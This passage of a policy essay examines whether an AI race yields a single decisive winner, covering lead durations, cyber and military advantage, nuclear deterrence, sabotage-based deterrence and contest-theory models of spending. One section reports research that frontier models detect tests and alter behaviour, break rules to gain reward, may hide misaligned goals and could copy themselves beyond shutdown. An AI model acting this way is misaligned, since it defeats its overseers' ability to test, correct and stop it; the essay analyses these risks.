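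Anthropic has an obvious interest in the first scenario, because the restrictions would hurt Chinese competitors, whose cheap models limit what it can charge. The forecast could still be right, and the 21-month calculation above gives it some support. But a lead of 12 to 24 months would be about two to three times the historical average. The gap was last that large in May 2024, and most of it disappeared within eight months, with American export controls already in force. Anthropic would say that the controls had too many loopholes. Its forecast depends on governments closing nearly all of them, including those through other countries and Anthropic's own customer accounts.

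Even if the policy kept China 18 months behind, it would give the lead to a country rather than to a single company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with one another. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

### Whether short leads will stay short

If progress continues at its recent pace, this record is strong evidence against the second premise. A lab that is seven weeks ahead doesn't have time to reorganise an economy or build an army, and the same is probably true of a country that is five months ahead. A prediction that the next lead will last for years needs to explain why it would differ from earlier ones.

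AI that accelerates AI research is the best candidate for making a lead grow. Epoch's leading scores have followed a straight line since September 2024, so past leads are mostly evidence of how leads behave when progress is steady. If American research became four times as fast while a Chinese lab four months behind stayed at the old speed, the gap would be about 19 points by the time the Chinese lab reached the level where the Americans were when they sped up. That is nearly the gap between o1 and Fable 5, which came out 18 months apart.

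Several ways of catching up would also become less effective. A leader that kept its best model for internal research would give rivals nothing to distil and no public proof that its methods worked. Spies and departing employees could still carry ideas out, but perhaps not fast enough. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to self-improvement will probably diminish, so competitors will soon catch up once their own systems enter the loop. They may be right about the returns, but it is doubtful that competitors would catch up soon. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, a leader that entered the loop six months before its rival still had software three times as good as the rival's a year after the leader started.

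Whether a lead produces a single winner depends mainly on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, which is usually another American lab. If that rival is seven weeks behind and the leader becomes four times as fast, the gap grows to about 7.5 points. That is slightly less than the gap between closed and open models in early 2026, which didn't give anyone a decisive advantage. If the leader becomes ten times as fast, the gap grows to about 19 points, and the seven-week lead might then be enough to matter.

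## Whether a technical lead gives power over rivals

The third premise of the case for a single winner is that a lead that widened and lasted would give its holder power over others, and the fourth is that the holder would stay in control of the AI. Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (CSET, 2026) divides the third premise into steps. Better AI has to provide a specific competitive advantage, and the leader then needs a plan for turning that advantage into victory while an adversary tries to prevent it. Lohn expects AI to be decisive for some tasks, but to make little difference to others or even do harm.

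### The case for military superiority

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for the third premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

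Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress were ten times as fast, a rival two or three years behind would be 20 to 30 years behind at the old pace, as Iraq was. At that rate, a five-month lead, roughly what the United States has had over China for most of 2026, would equal only about four years of military progress, and a seven-week lead a little over one. For five months to equal 25 years, progress would have to be 60 times its old pace.

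A leader could use its advantage in three main ways:

- Cyber operations could disable the computers that a rival's forces and economy depend on.
- Weapons development could produce better drones, sensors and missile defences, or entirely new weapons of mass destruction.
- Economic pressure could come from outproducing rivals or from deciding who gets access to the best AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an "entente strategy", which Mateusz quotes. A coalition of democracies would share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support.

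A leader can use software as soon as it works, but needs factories to produce new weapons or economic growth. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build those factories. He thinks the leaders' economies could far outgrow everyone else's within a decade, but that is a very long time for a lead in AI to last.

### From designs to forces

In a 2026 essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI could allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that even if a model scores higher on a benchmark, someone still has to obtain the minerals and make the components for the drones, train the units and move everything to where the fighting is.

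Suppose one country designs a better drone five months before its rival, but needs 18 months to manufacture it and train people to use it. If the rival has better factories and needs only 12 months, it will have the new drones first. Even in the Gulf War, the coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces and over five weeks bombing before it sent in ground troops. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for another 12 years, although the coalition had set out only to free Kuwait.

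The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adopting a general-purpose technology widely matters more than inventing it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to America having many more ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use across industries. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes the competition with China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, not a sprint to build the first AGI.

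China seems to be betting on adoption. JPMorganChase describes a Chinese strategy of using AI throughout the domestic economy and exporting cheap models that are "good enough". Military benefits may also depend more on how forces use AI than on who has the best model. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, delegated command and resilience to cyberattack.

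The technologies in Ding's examples took decades to spread, though, partly because people had to learn to use the new machines. AI that could do the engineers' work might spread much faster. The argument from adoption is therefore strong for AI like today's but weaker for AI that could install itself in a factory and redesign the production line.

The recent war with Iran illustrates the physical limits. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the US used AI to help select targets and struck more than 2,000 in four days. That pace ran down munitions that will take many months to replace, and faster targeting is of little use without missiles. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a small number of drones and mines. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the campaign, so the war doesn't show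 what much better AI could do.

### Nuclear retaliation

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even these. Better sensors might locate submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage weapons before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous economic and military advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He reasons that an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could build decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Arbel and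 Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked, which makes them hard to hack.

Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. If an attack stops each warhead independently with probability $q$, it stops all $N$ with probability $q^N$. Against 600 warheads, roughly China's arsenal in 2025, an attack that stopped each one with 99.9 percent probability would have a 55 percent chance of stopping them all. To be 95 percent sure that none got through, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.991 percent per warhead.

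This calculation leaves out attacks that disable many weapons at once, such as one on the system that sends launch orders. Such an attack might stop every warhead or none, and the attacker couldn't be sure which beforehand. Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that anyone can judge what superintelligence could do. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But a government considering an attack would be just as uncertain, and it would lose cities if it guessed wrong. For the next few years at least, nuclear retaliation looks like the biggest obstacle to world domination.

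### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Ferguson compares the American lead in AI with the American monopoly on atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. During those four years, the Soviet Union established communist rule across much of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own atomic bomb.

One reason the monopoly achieved so little is that the US had few atomic bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee didn't expect this to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

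The US also chose not to use its nuclear advantage, a restraint Ferguson calls striking. Few Americans wanted another world war so soon after the last one, and threatening to destroy Moscow wasn't a believable response to smaller provocations, such as a blockade.

The US also lost its nuclear monopoly sooner than it expected, before it had built the force needed to exploit it. In September 1949, the CIA's best guess was still that the first Soviet bomb would arrive in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union had tested one a few weeks earlier. Spies had helped it copy the design of the bomb the US dropped on Nagasaki. By 1953, the US had more than a thousand bombs, so a monopoly that lasted as long as the CIA expected would have been far more dangerous to the Soviet Union.

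To keep its nuclear monopoly, the US would have had to stop the Soviet programme by force and then inspect the country indefinitely. Arbel and Tokson think a lasting victory in AI would require something similar. The winner would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it afterwards, or threaten it with annihilation to keep it subordinate. They doubt that people who talk about winning the AI race have thought about this.

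Some differences between AI and the atomic bomb could make a lead in AI more powerful, and others could make it less so. A company can copy a finished model onto thousands of computers within hours, but each early bomb needed scarce material that took months to produce. AI can do research, whereas a bomb couldn't help to design the next one. A government could also use AI for coercion without killing anyone, while the bomb was useful for little besides mass destruction. On the other hand, AI leads have been much shorter than the four-year atomic monopoly, the knowledge spreads more easily, and the main rival already has nuclear weapons. The atomic monopoly shows that being the only country with a revolutionary weapon doesn't automatically give power over others, but a more ruthless government with a faster-acting technology might still gain it.

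### Claude Mythos Preview

A lead in AI should turn into power fastest in cyber operations, because they depend least on factories. Anthropic had such a lead in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Ferguson, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

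Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build working exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later the same month, was two to three months ahead. Roughly four months of ordinary progress separated the two models.

The gap looked even smaller in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both models completed an average of about 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack. By 13 May, GPT-5.5 was generally available, as the security researcher Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help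 from its user.

Two models can tie on one test and still differ in ability, and Anthropic was still improving its own. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. But the test networks were small and had nobody defending them, so the results can't show how the models would do against a well-prepared military.

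Anthropic used its lead mainly for defence. It gave more than 50 large organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, along with $100 million in credits, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Ferguson sees Glasswing more cynically, as a way to show rivals how powerful Anthropic's weapon was. Anthropic did not try to coerce anyone with the model, so we can't tell how much power it could have gained that way.

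A government might have used such a model to attack. In the short run attackers have an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to fix all of them. But attacks also reveal flaws, which defenders can repair. A cyber lead is therefore easier to use once, in a surprise attack, than to turn into lasting control.

Anthropic estimated that open-source and foreign developers would match Mythos in 6 to 18 months. The lower end of that range now looks about right, since open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October 2026, which would put them close to the level of Mythos Preview in April. The US as a whole therefore kept its lead over China for longer than Anthropic kept its lead over OpenAI. A six-month lead might be long enough to carry out a devastating cyberattack, but probably not to build the forces needed to follow it up.

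### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival can't be sure that a lead will be short, so it may act before the leader has finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this reaction. If one state tried to dominate the world with AI, they argue, it would threaten its rivals' survival whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction.

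For this to work, a rival has to notice the project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to risk retaliation. Critics doubt all of these:

- Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that attempts to assess its capabilities often miss the mark. If the decisive progress came from better software, satellites would see nothing unusual.
- It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project. A damaged training run might cost the leader only a few weeks.
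- Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the US going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think a government might still take that risk if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state has to attack first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to build. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. If a state sets its threshold for attacking under MAIM too low, it might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and if it sets it too high, it will act too late.

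*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from RAND's initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, calls MAIM compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten each other with preventive war. It proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also examines MAIM and its implications for policy. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on an AI project: make them unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish them, or offer the rival something better. Punishment works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, which also makes sabotage more tempting.

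AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes deliberately making everyone vulnerable through a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Countries would also publish all AI research, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040. This openness would make a secret project easier to detect. But the leader would first have to agree to give up its lead, so the plan needs a great deal of cooperation before sabotage can deter anyone.

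### Why a decisive prize invites attack

If deterrence failed, the leader's rivals might conclude that they had to attack while they still could. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state facing subjugation might think an early strike, perhaps with nuclear weapons, offered better odds than waiting. Mueller adds that a mistaken belief in the danger could be enough to prompt such a strike.

A war might also begin over Taiwan rather than at a data centre. Ferguson thinks China's obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not have to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the US to resist. An essay for the Lowy Institute describes another form of pre-emption, in which a government releases an unfinished and unsafe AGI just to stop its rival from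 going first.

There are reasons to doubt that states would attack. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see clear evidence of it. The history of the US atomic monopoly also gives some reassurance. The Soviet Union responded to it by spying and building its own bomb, and the US didn't attack to prevent this, though it knew a Soviet bomb was coming. However, neither side had an easy way to disarm the other, and covert sabotage of an AI project might look much easier.

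Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection mentioned above, that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. A faster and more transparent race could therefore be safer. In another chapter, Miles Brundage replies that speed itself causes accidents, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but a race for a decisive advantage gives every competitor a reason to keep secrets.

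Aschenbrenner wants the US to have a large lead partly for safety, so that it could use some of that lead to pause for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion. A two-month lead would leave no room for a pause. But as Bauschard points out, an overwhelming American lead could give China a reason to act before it is too late, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's strategy.

### Choosing a strategy before the answer is known

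Governments have to make decisions before they know whether a decisive advantage is possible. The RAND strategy paper that Clark summarises compares seven approaches for the United States.

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' projects |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
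| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, release AI in stages and prepare to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set limits, with ways to check compliance |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier development above set limits, and prevent or destroy foreign projects |
| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make useful AI safe |

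Dominance makes sense only if a decisive advantage is possible and the US could keep it. Deterrence works only if one country can suppress another's AI programme, and a moratorium works only if countries cooperate enough to enforce it. Rather than choose among these strategies, RAND recommends "Freedom of Action", in which the US spends money now to keep its options open. The money would go to research on AI safety, ways to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, technology to verify future agreements, and plans for emergencies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the US to concentrate on avoiding disaster instead of winning the race.

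Clark thinks current American policy is closest to acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Keeping options open seems sensible when so much is unknown, but countries can't postpone the choice forever. A moratorium gets harder as more countries acquire the necessary chips, as does co-development once rivals have organised their militaries around beating each other.

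### Who would hold the prize

The fourth premise is that the winner stays in control of its AI. Bauschard notices a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he treats AI as a tool that obeys the state. If developers can't control superintelligence, the country that builds it first hasn't won anything.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to take seriously the risk of losing control of an advanced AI. Training rewards an AI's behaviour, but developers mostly can't see the reasons behind it, so an AI with goals quite different from the intended ones might behave just as well during training. Frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Some have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of a reward. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even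 chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Once a superintelligence had copied itself across the internet, its makers couldn't simply switch it off.

Mateusz adds that AI might become able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation before it can give one country reliable control over another at an acceptable moral cost. Racing could also encourage people to voluntarily hand control to AI. Arbel and Tokson give the example of Ukraine and Russia, which both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, because these drones are more effective.

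The winner might still keep control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Better safety methods might work, especially if the leader had time to use them. A country might also gain a useful advantage from AI that is excellent at a few military tasks and has no long-term goals. But this reply is strongest for modest advantages, since an AI able to defeat a great power could also threaten the state that built it.

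Even if AI is perfectly obedient, the prize might go to only a few people. Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular uprising. Past dictators needed many people to follow their orders, and those people could refuse. Aschenbrenner is thinking mainly of China, but the argument applies to any country where a small group controls the machines. AI Futures Project goes further and predicts that racing to superintelligence will end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

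A democracy has some protection against this if control over its AI stays divided. Courts and legislatures can limit what the government does with it, and several American companies of similar strength can limit one another. The race could weaken that protection. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such a programme could put the most powerful systems under a single command.

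## How the size of a prize changes effort

Competitors who expect a single winner may behave differently from those who don't, whether or not they are right. Economists use contest theory to work out how much people spend trying to win when the losers don't get their money back. Its simplest models account for the money and effort competitors put in, but not the danger that a fast AI race might create for everyone.

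### When spending buys a better chance

Suppose several labs compete for a prize worth $V$. In the basic Tullock contest, where decisiveness is 1, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a lab spends $x$ and its rivals together spend $Y$, its expected profit is

$$V\frac{x}{x+Y} - x$$

One more unit of spending raises the lab's expected winnings by $VY/(x+Y)^2$, so the lab should keep spending until this falls to 1. If all $n$ labs are alike, then $Y = (n-1)x$, and the equilibrium is

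$$x = V\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

If each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two labs competing for a prize of 100 will each spend 25. Neither can gain by changing its spending alone. A lab that spent 26 would raise its chance from 50 to about 51 percent, which is worth 0.98 but costs 1. With four labs, each spends less, 18.75, because it has a smaller chance of winning, but their total spending rises from 50 to 75. If all four halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and they would save 37.5 in total, but each could then gain by spending a little more than the others.

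Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a more general formula. With $\gamma$ as contest decisiveness, each contestant spends

$$x = \gamma V\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

Doubling the prize doubles spending, and so does doubling the decisiveness $\gamma$. With two labs and a prize of 100, each spends 12.5 if $\gamma = 0.5$, 25 if $\gamma = 1$ and 50 if $\gamma = 2$. At $\gamma = 2$ the labs together spend the whole prize, and above that the formula stops applying because neither lab would knowingly spend more than it expects to win. Spending stays the same when effort becomes more expensive. If the price of chips doubles, each lab buys half as many.

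A bigger prize also attracts more contestants. Corchón assumes that people enter only if they expect to earn at least as much as they could elsewhere. If they could earn 4 elsewhere and $\gamma = 1$, a prize of 100 attracts five contestants, who spend 80 in total. A prize of 400 attracts ten, who spend 360, so total spending grows faster than the prize.

### When the biggest spender always wins

As $\gamma$ grows, luck matters less. In the limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their bid. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out all the equilibria of this game.

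No fixed bid is safe in an all-pay auction. Suppose the prize is worth 100. If one lab commits 40, the other can win by committing 41. The first would then prefer 42, and so on until the bids approach 100. At that point one lab would do better to drop out, but then the other is spending far more than it needs to. In equilibrium, two equal labs each choose an amount at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A lab that spends 30 then has a 30 percent chance of winning, so it expects to break even, as it does at any other amount up to 100.

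Each of the two labs spends 50 on average, so their average total equals the prize of 100. In any one contest, they might together spend anywhere from 0 to 200. Adding more equal rivals doesn't change the average total, because two are already enough to bring it up to the full value of the prize.

### Weak rivals and comfortable leaders

If the prize is worth 100 to one lab and 40 to the other, the weaker lab will never spend more than 40, so the stronger one doesn't need to either. The stronger lab chooses an amount between 0 and 40 and spends 20 on average. The weaker lab spends nothing 60 percent of the time and otherwise also chooses an amount between 0 and 40, so it spends 8 on average. Total spending averages 28, and the stronger lab wins 80 percent of the time.

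If the prize were worth 40 to both labs, they would spend 40 in total. Raising its value to one of them from 40 to 100 lowers the total. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) describes the usual explanation, which economists call the discouragement effect. The stronger lab deters the weaker one, which then spends less. The stronger lab doesn't need to spend more, even though it has more to gain.

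This result depends on the contest being very decisive. The table compares such a contest with the basic Tullock contest, where a weak lab always has some chance of winning.

| Value of the prize to each lab | Total spending, Tullock contest | Average total spending, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 and 40 | 28.6 | 28 |
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 100 |

In the Tullock contest, raising the stronger lab's prize from 40 to 100 doubles that lab's spending and lowers the weaker lab's only slightly, from 10 to 8.2.

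A leader can also spend less in a Tullock contest if its advantage is a head start rather than a stronger desire to win. Corchón considers two contestants who value the prize equally, at $V$, but would have unequal chances of winning, $q_1$ and $q_2$, if they spent the same amount. Each then spends $q_1q_2V$. With a prize of 100 and even chances, each spends 25. If one lab has a 90 percent chance and the other 10 percent, each spends only 9, because spending more would help the laggard little and the leader is already likely to win.

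These calculations assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is, which is rarely true in AI. Kirkegaard studied an all-pay auction in which each contestant knows its own valuation but not its rival's. If the two contestants start out equal, making one slightly stronger causes both to spend more. The weaker one still gives up if the gap becomes enormous. So a small or uncertain lead may intensify a race, though a large and obvious one may calm it.

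### Effort follows the spread

In the examples so far the loser gets nothing, so the size of the prize and the prize spread are the same. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, separate them. Two workers compete for a fixed winner's payment $W_1$, and the other receives $W_2$. Each worker's output is the sum of effort and luck, and the one with the higher output wins. It doesn't matter by how much. If the workers are equally able, each increases effort until

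$$\text{cost of one more unit of effort} = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

where $g(0)$ is how much one more unit raises the chance of winning when the two are level.

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort, as with the two countries in RAND's model, so prizes of 100 and 95 produce no more effort than prizes of 10 and 5. The level of the prizes affects only whether people enter.

Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to company president, even though the person's skills haven't tripled. The large raise gives all the vice-presidents a reason to work hard. They also find that luck weakens incentives. If luck follows a bell curve and its typical size doubles, $g(0)$ halves, and the employer needs twice the spread to get the same effort.

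With more than two contestants, giving all of a fixed sum to the winner doesn't always produce the most effort. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) explain in *Choosing Your Own Luck* that if each extra unit of effort in an all-pay auction costs more than the last, a winner-take-all prize produces the least effort of any division that gives the last-placed contestant nothing. It produces the most if each extra unit costs less than the last. A race for computing power could resemble either case, since scarce chips get more expensive as labs buy more of them, but large data centres can be cheaper per chip.

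### Why contestants gamble

The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model can choose how hard to work but not how much risk to take, while AI labs can choose both. A lab can spend its budget on a larger version of a method that already works, or on a new method that will probably fail but might beat everyone else's.

A winner-take-all prize encourages a lab that is behind to take risks. Suppose the leader will score 100 and the laggard can safely score 90, so the laggard will lose if it plays safe. If it switches to a method with a one in four chance of scoring 120 and a three in four chance of scoring 80, its average is still 90, but it wins a quarter of the time. It would even accept a method that scores 110 a quarter of the time and 60 otherwise, which lowers its average to 72.5, because it gets nothing whether it loses by 10 points or 40. The leader has reason to avoid risk, because it wins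 if nothing surprising happens.

Evenly matched labs may also gamble if there are many of them. Suppose ten labs can each safely score 100, so each has a 10 percent chance of winning. If one lab switches to a gamble with an equal chance of scoring 80 or 120, its chance of winning rises to 50 percent, so the other nine have a reason to gamble too. With only two labs, the same gamble would leave a lab's chance at 50 percent.

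Risk-taking can also weaken the incentive to work. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) finds that when contestants in a Lazear-Rosen tournament can choose their own level of risk, they take too much risk and make little effort, because extra effort improves their chance of winning less when the outcome depends more on luck. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, though this might work better in a workplace than in a technological race.

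Kim and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they compare ways to divide a fixed sum when contestants can choose both their effort and any gamble that leaves their average output unchanged. For a wide range of effort costs, the winner-take-all division then produces the most effort, even where it would have produced the least without gambling. A contestant that needs an exceptional result can make a moderate effort and choose a risky design that might achieve it, instead of relying on exhausting and expensive effort.

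In 1829, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a contest, the Rainhill Trials, to find the best locomotive design. *Cycloped* was a fairly predictable entry because a horse powered it. *Novelty* was a new type of locomotive that could have been unusually powerful or failed spectacularly. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won. The railway could tolerate failures because it needed only one good engine and a failed entry mainly harmed its builder. But someone who dislikes extreme outcomes would prefer to share the prize more equally, even if that meant less effort.

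Laboratory experiments support the link between unequal prizes and risk. Kim and colleagues report that *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) found more widely dispersed results when prizes were more unequal. Some people also gamble when it doesn't help them. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) studied tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of participants followed that strategy in the first rounds. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when they no longer saw what the winners had done.

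### Patent races

Tullock contests end after a single decision, but research takes time. In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled a patent race in which each firm pays for its research at the start. A firm that spends more is likely to succeed sooner, and the first to succeed gets the patent.

If a firm's expected rate of success is proportional to its spending, and firms don't mind waiting, its chance of being first equals its share of total spending. The race then has the same equilibrium as the Tullock contest. With a prize of 100, going from two firms to four cuts each firm's spending from 25 to 18.75 but raises the total from 50 to 75, so the invention arrives in two thirds of the time on average. The earlier arrival is the only benefit of the extra 25. If society gains little from having the invention sooner, most of that extra spending is wasteful duplication.

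Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz described a similar problem in 1980, in which each firm may do less research than would be best for society while the industry as a whole does too much, because firms repeat one another's work. Duplication isn't always wasteful, though. Independent attempts are useful if nobody knows which approach will work, and an invention can be worth far more to its users than to the patent holder.

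An additional rival can make each firm spend less or more, depending on when firms pay for research. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed Loury's model so that firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. In their version, each firm spends faster when it has more rivals, partly because it expects to pay for a shorter time.

Neither model lets one firm get ahead and the other respond. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied this in the 1980s with races in which firms have to complete a series of steps. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap between them narrows. A best-of-three version of the Tullock contest, with 100 for the overall winner, shows the same pattern:

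| Score | Leader spends | Follower spends | Total for the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 (each lab) | 16.4 (each lab) | 32.8 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| 1–1 | 25 (each lab) | 25 (each lab) | 50 |

At 1–1, the next round is an ordinary contest for 100. Each lab spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. At 1–0, the leader gets 100 if it wins the next round and still expects 25 if it loses, so winning is worth 75 more to it than losing. The follower expects 25 if it wins, because that ties the score, and gets nothing if it loses. With only 25 at stake, it spends much less than the leader.

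Spending is highest when the labs are level near the end. This prediction is worrying for AI because the leading lab has often changed within weeks. Labs might see every model release as decisive, particularly if they expect AI-driven research to make the next lead permanent. The prediction also implies that helping a distant follower catch up would intensify the race, even if it made a single winner less likely.

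### A contest for artificial general intelligence

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri have applied this kind of theory to AGI. In their model, team $i$'s chance of winning when it spends $x_i$ and its rival spends $x_j$ is

$$p_i = a_i\,\frac{x_i}{b_i + x_i + x_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the highest chance that the team's technology allows and $b_i$ is how difficult the research is. Because of $b_i$, a team can fail even if it has no rivals. Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams care about winning, not profit, and will spend as much as they can without expecting a loss.

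Suppose AGI is worth 100, and the difficulty is 10 for both teams. Team A's technology gives it at most a 40 percent chance of building AGI, and Team B's gives it at most 35 percent. Team A can break even as long as the two teams together spend no more than 30, but Team B can break even only if they spend no more than 25. Team A therefore spends 30 and Team B stays out. Team A then has a 30 percent chance of building AGI, and otherwise nobody builds it.

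Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will ever compete seriously for AGI, perhaps half a dozen, and that this makes controlling it less daunting. The number is plausible, but their model is weak evidence for it because, strictly, the model predicts a single team unless the best ones are exactly tied. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) points out that in a Tullock contest between profit-seeking rivals, at least two always compete. Weaker rivals can still stay out. If the prize is worth 100 to the strongest rival and 40 to the second strongest, a third will enter only if the prize is worth more than about 28.6 to it.

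In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a team's goals can outweigh its technology. If Team A starts to maximise profit while Team B still cares only about winning, Team A cuts its spending to about 4.4 and Team B enters with 20.6. Team B then has about a 21 percent chance of building AGI and Team A only 5 percent, although Team A has the better technology. A government or founder determined to be first could therefore overtake a more capable company that has to earn a return.

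Naudé and Dimitri also add an intermediate prize for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. Suppose this prize is worth 20, and Team A's technology allows up to a 50 percent chance of getting it. If both teams again maximise their chance of winning, Team A spends 40 instead of 30, and its chance of building AGI rises from 30 to 32 percent. They warn that this makes public control more urgent, because AGI is more likely.

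This seems to contradict Lazear and Rosen, in whose model a better second prize reduces effort. The results differ because Lazear and Rosen's loser receives $W_2$ just for taking part, while a team in Naudé and Dimitri's model has to do research to have any chance of the intermediate prize. A country that can adopt AGI after someone else builds it has less reason to race. But if only labs with near-frontier models can earn money from AI, profits for the runners-up give more labs a reason to build such models.

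## How prizes weaken caution in one-shot models

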